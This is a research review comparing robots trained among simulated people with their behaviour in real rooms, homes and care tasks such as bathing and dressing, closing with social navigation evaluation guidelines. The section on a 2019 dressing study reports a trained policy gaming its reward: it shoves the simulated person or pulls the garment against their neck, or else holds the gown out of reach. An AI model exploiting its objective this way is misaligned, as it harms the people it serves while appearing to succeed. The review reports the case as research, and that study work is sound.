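| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and ReAct robot | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and fine-tuned robot | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

People succeeded nearly as often with a robot partner as with a human one. But they needed 40 per cent more steps with ReAct than people working alone, and 13 per cent more with the fine-tuned model, even though the fine-tuned robot took over a quarter of the work.

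When a language model controlled both the robot and the human avatar, success was only 73 per cent with the ReAct robot and 70 per cent with the fine-tuned one. Chang and colleagues explain that people adapt to the robot's mistakes, whereas the simulated human can't recover from them. People working alone succeeded 93 per cent of the time, so the mixed teams' high scores mostly reflect the people's own ability.

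The robots in Habitat 3.0 made people faster, probably because their task was much easier than the one in *PARTNR*. They knew where both objects were and where to put them, while the *PARTNR* robots had to search the home and interpret instructions. The *PARTNR* robots also ran on language models from 2024, so a robot with a newer model might not slow people down. The team's success rate would still be a poor measure of that robot, because people would keep correcting its mistakes.

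Simulated people still don't adapt much in recent work. *HARP-Bench* (2026), which tests robot arms that work at a table near people, animates its avatars with scripted events and leaves adaptive human models to future work. It counts any collision with the avatar as a failure.

### What a keyboard leaves out

A participant at a keyboard may be annoyed when Spot walks into the avatar, but can't be hit or knocked over and so has no reason to flinch. The test therefore can't show whether people would jump back, freeze or refuse to share a hallway with a robot that size. Agrawal and colleagues, who studied how people rate a robot in virtual reality, note that a real robot's noise, physical presence and apparent danger might make reactions stronger.

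The distance people keep from a robot in a simulator could be shorter or longer than the distance they would keep from a real one. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) expected that people might stay further from a real robot arm, because they know a simulated one can't hit them. But *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality.

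Participants also walk differently, because the avatar has only one gait and they can't lean away or turn a shoulder to squeeze past. Even with a headset, movement may not be natural. Agrawal and colleagues slowed their virtual pedestrians to 0.85 metres per second to reduce motion sickness.

The controls can change how people divide the work with the robot. In a pilot test, Hümmer and colleagues found that people moved parts faster by dragging them with a mouse than by lifting them in the laboratory. At that speed, they would have done more of the job themselves. The researchers added a traffic light that told people when to pick up the next part, and adjusted its timing so that human and robot speeds matched in both settings. With this correction, their 29 participants made similar assembly decisions in the browser and in the laboratory. The efficiency figures from Habitat 3.0 also depend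 on how fast the avatar walks and picks things up.

Dallas and colleagues gave 28 people the same job in real university buildings or in an on-screen copy. Participants protected computer servers from intruders and overheating, with the help of two patrol robots that sent alerts. The researchers measured how fast each person walked and set that person's avatar to the same speed.

Performance and trust didn't differ significantly between the two groups. With 14 people in each, however, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or more. The groups differed more clearly in how they described what they did. Participants in the real buildings said they mostly stayed in the monitoring room and found the job physically demanding, while those at the screen said they patrolled more and found it mentally demanding. Several of those at the screen complained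 that their avatar was too slow, although it moved at their own walking pace.

Similar scores can therefore come from quite different behaviour. This matters more for social navigation than for server security, because where people stand and walk determines how often they meet the robot.

### Checking a simulated partner against real routines

Developers still need simulated partners for training and for most of their testing. One way to make these partners more credible is to compare them with records of what real people do. *PACT*, a system from He, Li and colleagues (May 2026), relies on such a comparison. They trained a household robot to decide whether to help straight away or ask a question first. The robot's partner is a simulated person with a personality, habits and a daily routine.

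The simulated person and the checks on it come from *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A language model receives a profile of someone's character and habits. For each hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., it proposes an intention, such as tidying the living room, and breaks it into smaller tasks. It also receives the intentions from earlier hours, so that the day's activities are consistent. An avatar in Habitat 3.0 then acts out the tasks.

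To compare these routines with real ones, Ma and colleagues asked six people to describe their personalities and record their intentions for five days. The language model then generated five days of intentions from each person's description. Two standard programs scored how similar the real and generated intentions were in meaning.

| Program | Simulated with the person's own profile | Simulated without a profile | Real and simulated people mismatched |
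|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.810 | 0.554 | 0.523 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.772 | 0.537 | 0.543 |

The two comparison columns are needed to interpret the first. Even mismatched people score above 0.5 because any two lists of household activities have something in common. The profile raises the score well above that level, so the simulated routine reflects something about the particular person.

This evidence from outside the simulator is useful, but it covers only six people and what they intended to do. Ma and colleagues removed the clock times before comparing the texts so that the shared format wouldn't inflate the scores. As a result, a simulated person who exercises at 9 a.m. could score as a good match for a real person who exercises at 6 p.m. The scores also don't measure how close people stand to a robot or whether they let it pass.

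In two further studies with 25 participants each, people tried to recognise the simulated characters from their routines. Given a profile, they picked the matching routine from three options 76 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They also matched descriptions to routines with 71 per cent accuracy. The characters are evidently consistent and distinct, but that does not mean they behave like real people.

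Ma and colleagues also let six real people take over from the language model. Participants typed their choices of objects and actions, and didn't steer the avatar. The robot's scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 across four test settings, within 0.02 of its scores with simulated people. In Habitat 3.0, by contrast, real people had doubled Learn-Single's success rate. The results probably differ because Ma's score depends on whether the robot guesses which tasks a person wants help with, and someone who types their choices has little opportunity to work around a bad guess.

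He and colleagues cite these results as validation for the simulated people in *PACT* and report no new comparison with real routines. But the robot in *PACT* also asks questions, which the earlier checks didn't cover. The simulated person always answers with the true intention or task, because the program looks it up. A real person might answer vaguely, change their mind or tire of being asked. *PACT*'s main measure does penalise questions, by dividing the robot's accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80 per cent of the time and asks one question every two steps scores 0.53. The penalty is the same whether the person is resting on the sofa or carrying a hot pan.

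## Home-trained robots tested in real rooms with volunteers

In the Habitat 3.0 test, 30 people worked alongside a robot only in simulation. In two connected projects, developers trained policies among animated people in scans of real buildings, then ran them on four-legged robots in rooms with volunteers. The task is vision-and-language navigation, in which a robot follows directions in everyday language, such as to leave the bathroom, cross the hallway and stop beside a tall cabinet.

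### The first office test

The first project, *Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), used Matterport3D, a collection of 3D scans of 90 buildings. The scans show rooms and furniture, but nobody moves in them. The researchers compiled 145 descriptions of everyday activities, such as pacing while on the phone, and animated each one three times with a program that turns text into movement. They added about one person for every 67 square metres of floor, the average living space per person in the United States.

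The researchers then put a trained policy on a Unitree GO1, a four-legged robot, and ran it in an office. The robot moved half a metre at a time and turned in steps of 45 degrees. Its camera had a 180-degree view, but they cropped this to the middle 60 degrees to match the simulator, so anyone standing beside the robot was out of view.

Li and colleagues illustrate three runs. In one, the robot followed its directions through the empty office. In another, it walked around people and reached its goal. In the third, it collided with someone who unexpectedly changed what they were doing. Li and colleagues don't report how many runs they made, so the test doesn't show how often the robot succeeded.

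### More avatars, but little walking

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the simulator in *HA-VLN 2.0* after finding that more than half of the earlier animations didn't match their descriptions well. They kept 172 activities and adapted them to different settings, which produced 486 motion sequences for 26 types of indoor and outdoor area. A program placed each human figure near a suitable object, such as a sports fan near a television. Annotators then checked the figures through nine virtual cameras and moved any whose limbs passed through furniture. The team also used language models to generate suggestions for more figures, which it checked in four rounds. The finished simulator has 910 figures, some of them in groups of two to four.

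The figures don't react to the robot. Each sequence has 120 frames, or seven and a half seconds at the 2024 simulator's frame rate, and the program loops it regardless of where the robot is. Most figures also stay roughly in one place. Of those that move around, 85 per cent travel no more than 1.5 metres and 3.7 per cent travel more than two metres. A robot trained here gets plenty of practice at passing somebody who shifts about beside a sofa, but very little at passing somebody who crosses the room.

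Dong and colleagues also used language models to rewrite an existing set of instructions so that they mentioned people along the way, such as a family that the robot may see chatting on the porch and should be careful not to bump into. This raised the average length of the instructions from 27 to 112 words.

The robot in the new simulator can move in steps of 25 centimetres, whereas the 2024 version made it jump between fixed viewpoints. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of this change on BEVBert, a published navigation model. BEVBert succeeded in 26 per cent of runs in unfamiliar buildings when it took one-metre steps and the program checked for collisions only at the end of each step. When the program checked every 25 centimetres, success fell to 0.4 per cent. With long steps and few checks, a simulated robot can pass through a person without registering a collision.

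### Twelve rooms with and without people

For the physical test, Dong and colleagues used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner. They tested it in three living rooms, three offices, three hallways and three lobbies, with some runs in empty rooms and others among two to four volunteers who could move freely.

The researchers compared two models. VL uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and CMA-Base uses an older recurrent design. They trained one version of each model in a simulator without people, using the original short directions, and another with the avatars and the longer directions.

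The table gives the share of successful runs, first in empty rooms and then with volunteers.

| Policy | Living rooms | Offices | Hallways | Lobbies | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL, trained with avatars | 42% / 17% | 43% / 17% | 49% / 20% | 43% / 17% | 44% / 18% |
| VL, trained without avatars | 38% / 11% | 38% / 10% | 47% / 17% | 38% / 10% | 40% / 12% |
| CMA-Base, trained with avatars | 24% / 13% | 24% / 13% | 29% / 20% | 23% / 13% | 25% / 15% |
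| CMA-Base, trained without avatars | 23% / 8% | 26% / 8% | 30% / 13% | 24% / 7% | 26% / 9% |

Even the best policy succeeded in only 44 per cent of its runs when nobody was there, so the robot often had trouble simply following directions. When volunteers were present, its success rate fell to 18 per cent.

Dong and colleagues don't break down the extra failures by cause, and some may not have been collisions. In the simulator, a run succeeds if the robot stops within three metres of its goal without a collision, and coming within a metre of a person counts as a collision. If the researchers applied the same rule to the physical robot, some failures may have been close passes. Others may have happened because the robot detoured around a volunteer and then lost its way.

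The four policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in the real rooms. In simulated buildings not used in training, the success rates were 14 per cent for VL trained with avatars, 7 for CMA-Base trained with avatars, 6 for VL trained without them and 3 for CMA-Base trained without them. The two middle scores are too close for their order to be strong evidence, but the agreement supports testing in simulation better than Habitat 3.0's comparison of two policies does.

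All four policies did better among real volunteers than among avatars. This may be because volunteers can step aside, which avatars never do. The real routes may also have been easier, but the paper doesn't describe them in enough detail to tell.

The two models' designs date from 2020 and 2021, so a newer model might do better. However, NaVILA, a 2025 system for legged robots, succeeded in only 10 per cent of runs in unfamiliar simulated buildings when Dong and colleagues tested it without retraining.

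### Pauses and collisions

Dong and colleagues report that the robot frequently paused or gave way when people came towards it. In one hallway run, it stopped or changed course when volunteers appeared, and reached its goal. The researchers don't report how many pauses there were or how long they lasted, so it is unclear how often the robot was waiting sensibly and how often it had frozen.

Some of the pauses may have occurred because the policies need a view in all directions before each move, rather than because of people nearby. The simulator supplies this view instantly, but the physical robot had to turn on the spot to collect it. A volunteer could easily mistake such a pause for an invitation to go first, as some people did when a delivery robot paused near a lift.

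The robot's information also goes out of date while it turns. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 2.6 metres in two seconds, so someone across the room at the start of a turn could be right in front of the robot by the end. Dong and colleagues don't say how long each turn took, but this delay may have contributed to the collisions.

The illustrated failures all involve a volunteer who suddenly changed position. In an office and in a hallway, the robot ran into the person partway along its route. In a living room, it was heading past the sofa to the dining table when a volunteer stood up and moved into its path. The directions for that run included a warning that a person at the table might stand up and walk to another room, and an instruction to avoid them. The warning suggests that the researchers had planned some of the volunteers' movements.

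The simulator rarely provides this kind of encounter because few of its avatars walk more than two metres. More practice with avatars who get up and leave might help, but nobody has tested this on the robot.

Dong and colleagues also say that the robot had difficulty in tight corridors. But every policy succeeded at least as often in hallways as in any other type of room, with or without volunteers. Directions along a hallway are probably simpler to follow, which could hide the difficulty of passing people there.

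The paper leaves out how many volunteers took part in total, how fast the robot moved and whether anyone was hurt. It states that the study involved no human subjects, although volunteers shared the rooms with the robot.

### Did training with avatars help?

With volunteers present, VL succeeded in 18 per cent of runs if it had trained with avatars and 12 per cent if it hadn't. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the training carried over to real rooms. Whether the six-point gap could be due to chance depends on the number of runs, which the paper reports inconsistently. One passage describes each result as an average over 30 episodes across the three rooms of a type, or 120 runs per condition across the four types. Another refers to 30 trials in each room, or 360 runs per condition.

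If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each based on $n$ runs, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With $p_1 = 0.18$ and $p_2 = 0.12$, the results are:

| Runs per condition | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.046 | 1.3 |
| 360 | 0.027 | 2.3 |

Two equally good policies would differ by this much about one time in five over 120 runs, so the gap would be little evidence that one is better. A gap this large over 360 runs would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance.

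The reported success rates fit 90 runs per room type better than 30. With 30 runs, a rate of 8 per cent is impossible, because 2 out of 30 rounds to 7 per cent and 3 out of 30 is 10 per cent, yet the table contains 8 per cent twice. In all, 13 of its 32 room-type figures are impossible with 30 runs, while all 32 are possible with 90.

The number of successes can also be worked out by assuming 90 runs per room type. With volunteers, VL succeeded in 63 of 360 runs after training with avatars and in 43 of 360 after training without them. The gap calculated from these counts, which avoids the rounding in the percentages, is 2.1 standard errors. Equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about 3.5 per cent of the time.

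The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because the robot repeated its runs in the same twelve rooms, probably with many of the same volunteers. A room that is hard for both policies doesn't favour either, but a difference between sessions could. For example, if the volunteers walked around more on the day one policy was running, all of its runs that day would be harder. Even a small effect of this kind would matter, because the gap would fall just below the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors if the 360 runs carried only as much information as 310 independent ones.

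The results for the other model, CMA-Base, are harder to explain by luck. With volunteers present, it succeeded 54 times after training with avatars and 32 times after training without them, a gap of 2.5 standard errors under the same assumptions. Its success rate in empty rooms hardly changed. VL also improved in empty rooms, from 40 to 44 per cent, so part of its gain with volunteers may come from understanding directions better rather than behaving better around people.

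A harder problem is that the researchers changed two things at once, since the policies that trained with avatars also trained on the longer directions. The directions in the living-room example also mention a person, so a policy trained on similar directions may have had an advantage even if it had never practised with an avatar.

Results for BEVBert in the simulator give some idea of how much each change contributed. Dong and colleagues tested three versions of it among avatars, using the longer directions:

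| BEVBert's training | Success in unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|
| No avatars, original directions | 15% |
| Avatars, original directions | 15% |
| Avatars, longer directions | 21% |

Adding the avatars alone made no difference, and the improvement came only with the longer directions. This undermines the claim that practice with avatars helped the physical robot. Avatars may still be useful for training, because a robot trained on 27-word directions may get lost when given 112 words, leaving it little chance to show that it can avoid people. A fair test would give both versions of a policy the same directions and add avatars to the training of only one.

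### Humanoids that work with a person

In *MATE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the robot depended on a person to do part of the job, whereas the volunteers in HA-VLN 2.0 were mostly in the robot's way. The researchers built a system in which two people wearing virtual-reality headsets each control a humanoid robot in the same simulated room. They used it to record 903 joint demonstrations of five tasks, then created another 1,597 by altering details such as an object's position or how long a robot had to wait.

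The only task tested outside the simulator was a bottle relay. A partner puts a bottle down at an intermediate spot, and the robot walks over, picks it up, carries it to its destination and sets it down. In the simulator, the partner was another humanoid that replayed recorded movements. In the physical test, the partner was a person who varied where and when they put the bottle down. The robot relied on its own camera and joint sensors, with no further training.

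The robot succeeded in nine of ten runs with the simulated partner and seven of ten with the person. With so few runs, this is almost no evidence that its true success rates differ. If the true rate were 80 per cent in both settings, the results would still differ by two or more successes about 39 per cent of the time. Seven successes in ten runs is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

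The person may not have caused the lower score. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to differences in what the camera saw, the object's shape and how contact worked. The person only had to put down a bottle, so the robot mainly needed to detect that it had arrived and pick it up. The test therefore shows that a policy trained with a robot partner can take over an object from a human one, but it provides little evidence of whether the robot would keep a comfortable distance or react if the person came back for the bottle.

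Although the robot received no further training, its earlier training had also made the room partly familiar. Yu and colleagues had replayed the demonstrations in a virtual scene adapted to resemble the real room, including its layout and camera position, and trained the policy on the resulting images.

Tasks that involve closer contact with people are harder for robots. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) describes policies trained entirely in simulation for five kinds of interaction, including hugging. On a physical Unitree G1 humanoid with a human partner, the policies succeeded in 31 of 50 trials, with ten trials for each interaction. In one run of about 30 seconds, the robot completed three hugs in a row.

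That project also had a problem that can easily go unnoticed in simulation. When the robot moved, its depth camera lost the outline of the person in front of it. The developers solved this by estimating distances from the ordinary colour image instead. A policy that has learned exactly how to respond to a partner can still fail if the robot's camera loses track of them.

### Homes with people living in them

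Volunteers in a laboratory living room don't have to cook dinner or look after children, so the obvious next step is a trial in an occupied home. A search of research papers and news reports found no such trial from 2026 whose developers disclose that they trained the robot with simulated people. One may exist, because companies don't always publish their training methods. He et al. trained a household robot with simulated people but evaluated it in the Habitat 3.0 simulator.

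The robotics company Figure ran the largest recent home test. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure's humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen. They completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model that hadn't first trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour. The success rate doesn't measure how the robots behave around residents, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* doesn't mention whether anyone was at home.

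Another company, 1X, plans to learn from its customers' homes. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the company's NEO humanoid, the first owners will get a robot that can do only basic chores on its own. For unfamiliar tasks, they can book a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot using a virtual-reality headset, which also provides training data. This data could show how real residents move around a robot, although they would be reacting to one controlled by a person.

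Academic trials in homes have mostly avoided the problem of predicting people. In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), a man with limited mobility operated a four-legged robot at home, with some help from an automatic positioning system. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people with paralysis used faint signals from their muscles to control a wheeled robot with an arm. Both robots could be very useful to their operators, who still made most of the decisions about where the robots went and what they did.

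The robot in *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) was more independent. It worked without an operator, but it followed a plan the researchers had drawn up for each family. It spent about four days with each of eight families and reminded them about their routines. Before speaking, it moved into position and took a picture, which its software analysed to check whether the moment was suitable.

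## Care robots that touch people

In care tasks such as washing someone's back, the robot is meant to touch the person. It has to put the cloth on the skin and press gently, and the person feels any error at once. A robot that reminds a family about bath time can stop half a metre from the ideal spot and still do its job. Most of the simulators in the navigation studies treat contact with a person as a failure, so they don't need to model what happens after it.

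### Why contact is harder to simulate

A rough calculation shows how small the margin is. Suppose that soft tissue pushes back like a spring with a stiffness $k$ of 1,000 newtons per metre. A tool that goes a distance $x$ too deep then presses with a force of

$$F = kx$$

A tool that is one centimetre too low presses on the person with an extra 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram, and one that is three centimetres too low adds 30. A tool that is one centimetre too high doesn't touch the person at all. These figures are only a guide, because real tissue varies across the body. By contrast, a three-centimetre error in a simulated pedestrian's position would hardly affect a navigation policy.

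A simulated patient needs a realistic shape, soft flesh and joints that move under pressure. *RCareWorld* (2022), a simulator for caregiving robots, models muscles and treats skin and fat as soft bodies. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bathing test on a simulated patient with soft tissue and limbs that shift when the robot pushes them. The researchers tuned the tissue to match measurements from a robot pressing on a medical manikin, and set force limits of 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen, which are 35 per cent of published pain thresholds.

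The best of the three controllers completed 102 of 140 runs, or 72.9 per cent. The robot also touched the correct region within the force limit in only 79 of those runs, or 56.4 per cent of the total. A test that checked only for completion would have counted the other 23 as successes. The benchmark involved no real people, and its patient never flinches or pulls away. Carers constantly adjust to such movements, and *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) lists these adjustments among the things earlier work left out.

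### Wiping backs and scratching forearms

In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested simulator-trained policies on people. Their system starts from a short written request, such as one to scratch a person's right forearm. AI models that can interpret images then pose a simulated person on furniture, place the robot and write its movements, while other models check each step. The system produced 50 care scenarios, and the researchers tried two on people. In one, the robot wiped the person's back and the backs of their legs with a towel. In the other, it scratched along the forearm three times.

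For each task, the system recorded 1,000 simulated demonstrations across 100 bodies of varying shape and pose, generated with SMPL-X, the body model behind Habitat 3.0's avatars. The researchers also varied the positions of the camera and the robot. The policy receives a point cloud of the person from a depth camera. One network uses these points to predict the next place the tool should go, and a second predicts the small movements that take it there. The policy receives no force measurements, and the simulated bodies had no soft tissue because simulating it would have required too much computation.

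The physical robot, a wheeled Stretch 3 with one arm, received no further training. Twelve people aged 18 to 35 took part, with two trials per condition. For bathing, the researchers stuck 15 Velcro squares to the participant's back and legs and counted how many the towel removed. For scratching, they counted how many of five markers on the forearm the tool touched. In one scratching condition, participants moved their arm once during the second pass, as far as they liked. The simulated tests used 20 bodies that hadn't appeared in training.

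The table gives the average share of targets completed.

| Task | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 80% | 86% |
| Scratching, arm still | 79% | 92% |
| Scratching, arm moved | 63% | 92% |

The results in the first two rows are encouraging, given that the policies had never touched a person. The researchers also tried bathing without a trained policy, by fitting a body model to a single photograph and carrying out the generated movements directly. This removed only 39 per cent of the squares, mainly because depth is hard to estimate from one photograph. In three test images, the fitted forearm was 6, 10 and 16 centimetres from the real one, although a forearm is only 5 to 8 centimetres wide. In the worst case, the fitted forearm was behind the real one, so a robot aiming for it would have pushed into the person's arm with no signal to make it stop. The researchers therefore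 didn't try this method for scratching.

### When the arm moves

Moving the arm lowered the score from 79 to 63 per cent with real people but made no difference in simulation. The drop is about 2.2 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The training bodies had many shapes and poses, but none moved during a demonstration. A policy can learn from such bodies where to scratch a new arm, but it is not trained to follow an arm that moves partway through.

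The scores may understate the effect of movement. If a marker counted when the tool touched it on any of the three passes, the 63 per cent includes markers touched on the first pass, before the arm had moved.

The simulated test was also too lenient to reveal the problem. It moved the arm by about two to three centimetres and counted a target as complete if the tool passed within two centimetres of it. A robot that repeated its old path exactly could therefore still complete every target after the arm had moved two centimetres. Participants chose their own movements, which may often have been larger.

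This difference in scoring also affects the other comparisons. A tool hovering one centimetre above the skin would succeed in the simulator and fail on a person. The Velcro test was stricter still, because the towel had to pull the squares off. Part of each gap between simulation and reality may therefore come from the scoring rather than the robot's behaviour. The drop from 79 to 63 per cent is not affected, since both figures come from real arms with the same markers. Rescoring the simulated runs by actual contact would show how much of the other gaps remains.

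### What the participants rated

After each trial, participants read the original request and rated how closely the robot had followed it on a scale from one to seven. The median rating was 5.0 for the bathing policy and 4.25 for the scratching policy. A statistical test indicated that moving the arm lowered the scratching ratings by less than one point, if at all. *GenPHRI* reports no separate ratings of comfort or safety. The scratching request asked for gentle, light contact, so a rough scratch might have lowered the score. But a low score could equally mean that the robot had missed half the forearm, and a robot that followed the right path could have scored well even if it pressed unpleasantly hard.

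The ratings weren't very sensitive to missed contact either. Bathing without a trained policy removed only half as many squares as bathing with one, but its score of 4.5 was not significantly below the trained policy's 5.0.

The participants' average age was 22. An older patient with fragile skin, or one who can't pull away, might find the same contact much less acceptable.

### Getting a sleeve onto an arm

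Robots that dress people must also handle cloth, which hides the arm from the camera and can snag on it. *GenPHRI* cites two dressing studies as evidence that simulator-trained controllers transfer to the real world despite loose garments and moving arms, but neither study showed a controller trained only in simulation working on people who moved. Zackory Erickson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-authored *GenPHRI*, both of these studies and two other dressing studies described below, so much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

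In the earlier study, *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019), Clegg, Erickson and colleagues trained the robot and the simulated person together. The person could have weak muscles, a stiff elbow or involuntary movements. This variety mattered because policies trained only with a fully capable person succeeded 53 per cent of the time when the person was weak and 57 per cent when the elbow was stiff.

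The robot also learned to exploit the simulated body during training. When the reward mainly favoured progress, it shoved the person or stretched the garment against their neck. When the researchers penalised force heavily from the start, it held the gown just out of reach and never dressed anyone. They solved this by first teaching it to dress the person and then raising the penalty. With a fully capable person and one sleeve, the force stayed below 50 newtons in 95 per cent of runs, up from 9 per cent.

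In the physical test, however, the robot dressed another robot, which held out an arm and imitated involuntary movements. The dressing robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with a straight arm and in all 20 with a bent one, and the measured force never exceeded 8.35 newtons. Those are good results, but a metal arm has no soft tissue and a robot can't be hurt.

In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a dressing policy on people after training it only in simulation, on arms that kept still. The policy succeeded in all 50 trials on a manikin, but in only 57 per cent of 425 trials with 17 participants. The sleeve still covered 86 per cent of the arm's length in the average trial. Coverage was higher than the success rate because a sleeve that stuck on the upper arm counted as a failure, even though most of the arm was dressed.

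The comparison is uneven because the participants held five different poses and the manikin only one, but the robot did worse with people even in the pose most like the manikin's. The researchers suspect this was because some arms were unlike any in training and people moved without noticing. In a few extra trials with one participant, the robot handled 5-degree changes in shoulder or elbow angle but failed when the elbow bent inwards by 10 degrees. The simulated cloth was also stretchier than real cloth, so pulling too high could work in the simulator but made a real sleeve catch on the arm.

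A force sensor can detect a caught sleeve, which is hard to detect with a camera. Simulators model the force of cloth on a body too poorly to be used for training, so in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 264 real trials with 11 people to train a model to predict it. Their dressing robot chooses moves using a policy trained in simulation and rejects those likely to press too hard. With ten new participants who kept still, it covered 81 per cent of the arm, compared with 71 per cent without the force check.

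In simulation, the same check had lowered coverage from 77 to 74 per cent. A developer who relied on the simulator would have concluded that gentleness slightly reduces performance, but with real people it improved performance by preventing snags. Participants rated success, force and comfort separately, and the median rating for each was 6 out of 7.

### Dressing people who move

The second study that *GenPHRI* cites, *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), let participants move. The researchers first trained the policy in simulation on still arms, without force data. They didn't expect that training alone to prepare it for real movement, so they trained it further on 192 real trials with eight people, which means the study is not an example of zero-shot transfer.

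The finished robot pulled a sleeve over an average of 85 per cent of the arm in 168 trials, while the 12 participants waved, used a phone, scratched their heads or improvised. When they lowered the arm, coverage fell to 60 per cent. In that position the sleeve hid almost the whole arm from the camera, and some people pulled down hard on the garment and the robot. In one failure, the sleeve caught beneath the elbow.

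Participants again rated force and comfort separately, and they rated the policy with the extra training significantly better on both than the simulator-only policy. They also rated how well the robot coped with their movements. The extra training was meant to improve this, and the policy with it scored higher, but not significantly.

A robot can also dress a moving person without having practised with moving people. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dressing in Motion*, trained a robot on 210 real demonstrations in which a human operator dressed people who kept still. During a trial, a separate program tracks the uncovered part of the arm and shifts the robot's path to follow it. With nine participants, who kept still until the hand was in the sleeve, the robot covered 88 per cent of the arm. Tracking helped most with a windbreaker, raising coverage from 50 to 83 per cent. A similar tracker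 might also help the *GenPHRI* robot follow a forearm, but nobody has tried it.

These studies also stopped the robot at very different forces: 18 newtons in the trials by Hao's team, and 120 newtons, measured at the tool, in *Dressing in Motion*. Completing a trial is therefore much stronger evidence of gentleness in Hao's study. However, participants in *Dressing in Motion* rated the robot above the alternatives for comfort.

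### Simulating a patient who helps

Helping someone stand up depends on what that person does with their own legs, so a robot needs to train with a simulated patient that moves too. Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained such a patient in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*. They used motion capture to record six participants standing up with help from a second person, who held two sticks in place of the robot's arms. The simulated patient earns rewards for moving like the participants and for getting to its feet. Its strength, size and style of movement vary from run to run.

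The simulated patient always tries to cooperate, which is another form of the reciprocity assumption. Before training the robot, the researchers also discarded runs that went wrong, so it had no examples of how to respond successfully when a patient's knees gave way or the patient decided to sit down again.

In simulation, the trained robot could help this patient stand up, and a second policy could lift and carry a seated patient. The researchers have run only preliminary experiments with the physical robot, which covered standing up but not lifting and carrying. The standing-up policy first needed further training on a small amount of real-world data.

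## What the published evaluation guidelines ask for

The MIT researchers counted interventions, Xie and Dames counted collisions, and Silva's team asked people how they felt. Each measure is reasonable, but nobody can use the results to rank the three robots. Francis and colleagues wrote their guidelines to make studies like these easier to compare.

### Where the guidelines came from

The guidelines grew out of discussions at the Social Navigation Symposium in 2022, where researchers presented a wide range of definitions, simulators and measures. The 31 authors include people who had run social navigation studies. Michael Everett and Jonathan How worked on the MIT robots, Peter Trautman analyzed the freezing robot problem, and Xuesu Xiao led the Performer-MPC pilot.

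Francis and colleagues say they wrote the guidelines because research groups had built tests for their own purposes and no comprehensive method existed. In computer vision, by contrast, shared tests had let researchers see which methods worked and where they failed. The guidelines are meant to help researchers choose a suitable test and describe it clearly enough for others to repeat. They don't prescribe a single test for every robot. Francis and colleagues name freezing as an example of a problem common enough to deserve systematic study.

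The text first appeared in 2023, and *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* published the journal version in 2025. Later work on evaluation, such as *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025), cites the journal version.

### Eight principles

The guidelines start from eight principles.

| Principle | Meaning | What a robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| P1: Safety | Protect people, other robots and the surroundings | Stop before it runs over someone's toe |
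| P2: Comfort | Cause no annoyance or stress | Pass at a steady speed without cutting anyone off |
| P3: Legibility | Make its goals easy to understand | Call out "corner" before a blind corner |
| P4: Politeness | Be considerate | Say "excuse me" when a narrow hallway forces it close to someone |
| P5: Social competency | Follow local norms | Keep to the side of the corridor that people there use |
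| P6: Understanding others | Predict and accommodate what people do | Notice that two people are talking and go around them |
| P7: Proactivity | Take the initiative to resolve a deadlock | Invite the person at the lift to go in first |
| P8: Context | Suit its behaviour to the situation | Put speed ahead of politeness when it carries an emergency drug |

Francis and colleagues suggest treating the first seven as goals that the robot pursues alongside its task, with context deciding how much each one matters. In symbols, the robot would maximise

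$$J = J_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i(\text{context})\, J_i$$

where $J_i$ measures how well the robot satisfies principle $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that principle in the current context. A robot delivering hospital post would give politeness a high weight, and one delivering an emergency drug would give it a low one. The guidelines offer no method for setting the weights, and several of the $J_i$ have no accepted measure. The principles are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a reward for training.

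The qualities on the list can also conflict. A robot that waits for everyone is safe and polite, but if the people are waiting for the robot, nobody moves. This is partly why the list includes proactivity, which makes freezing a social failure as well as a technical one.

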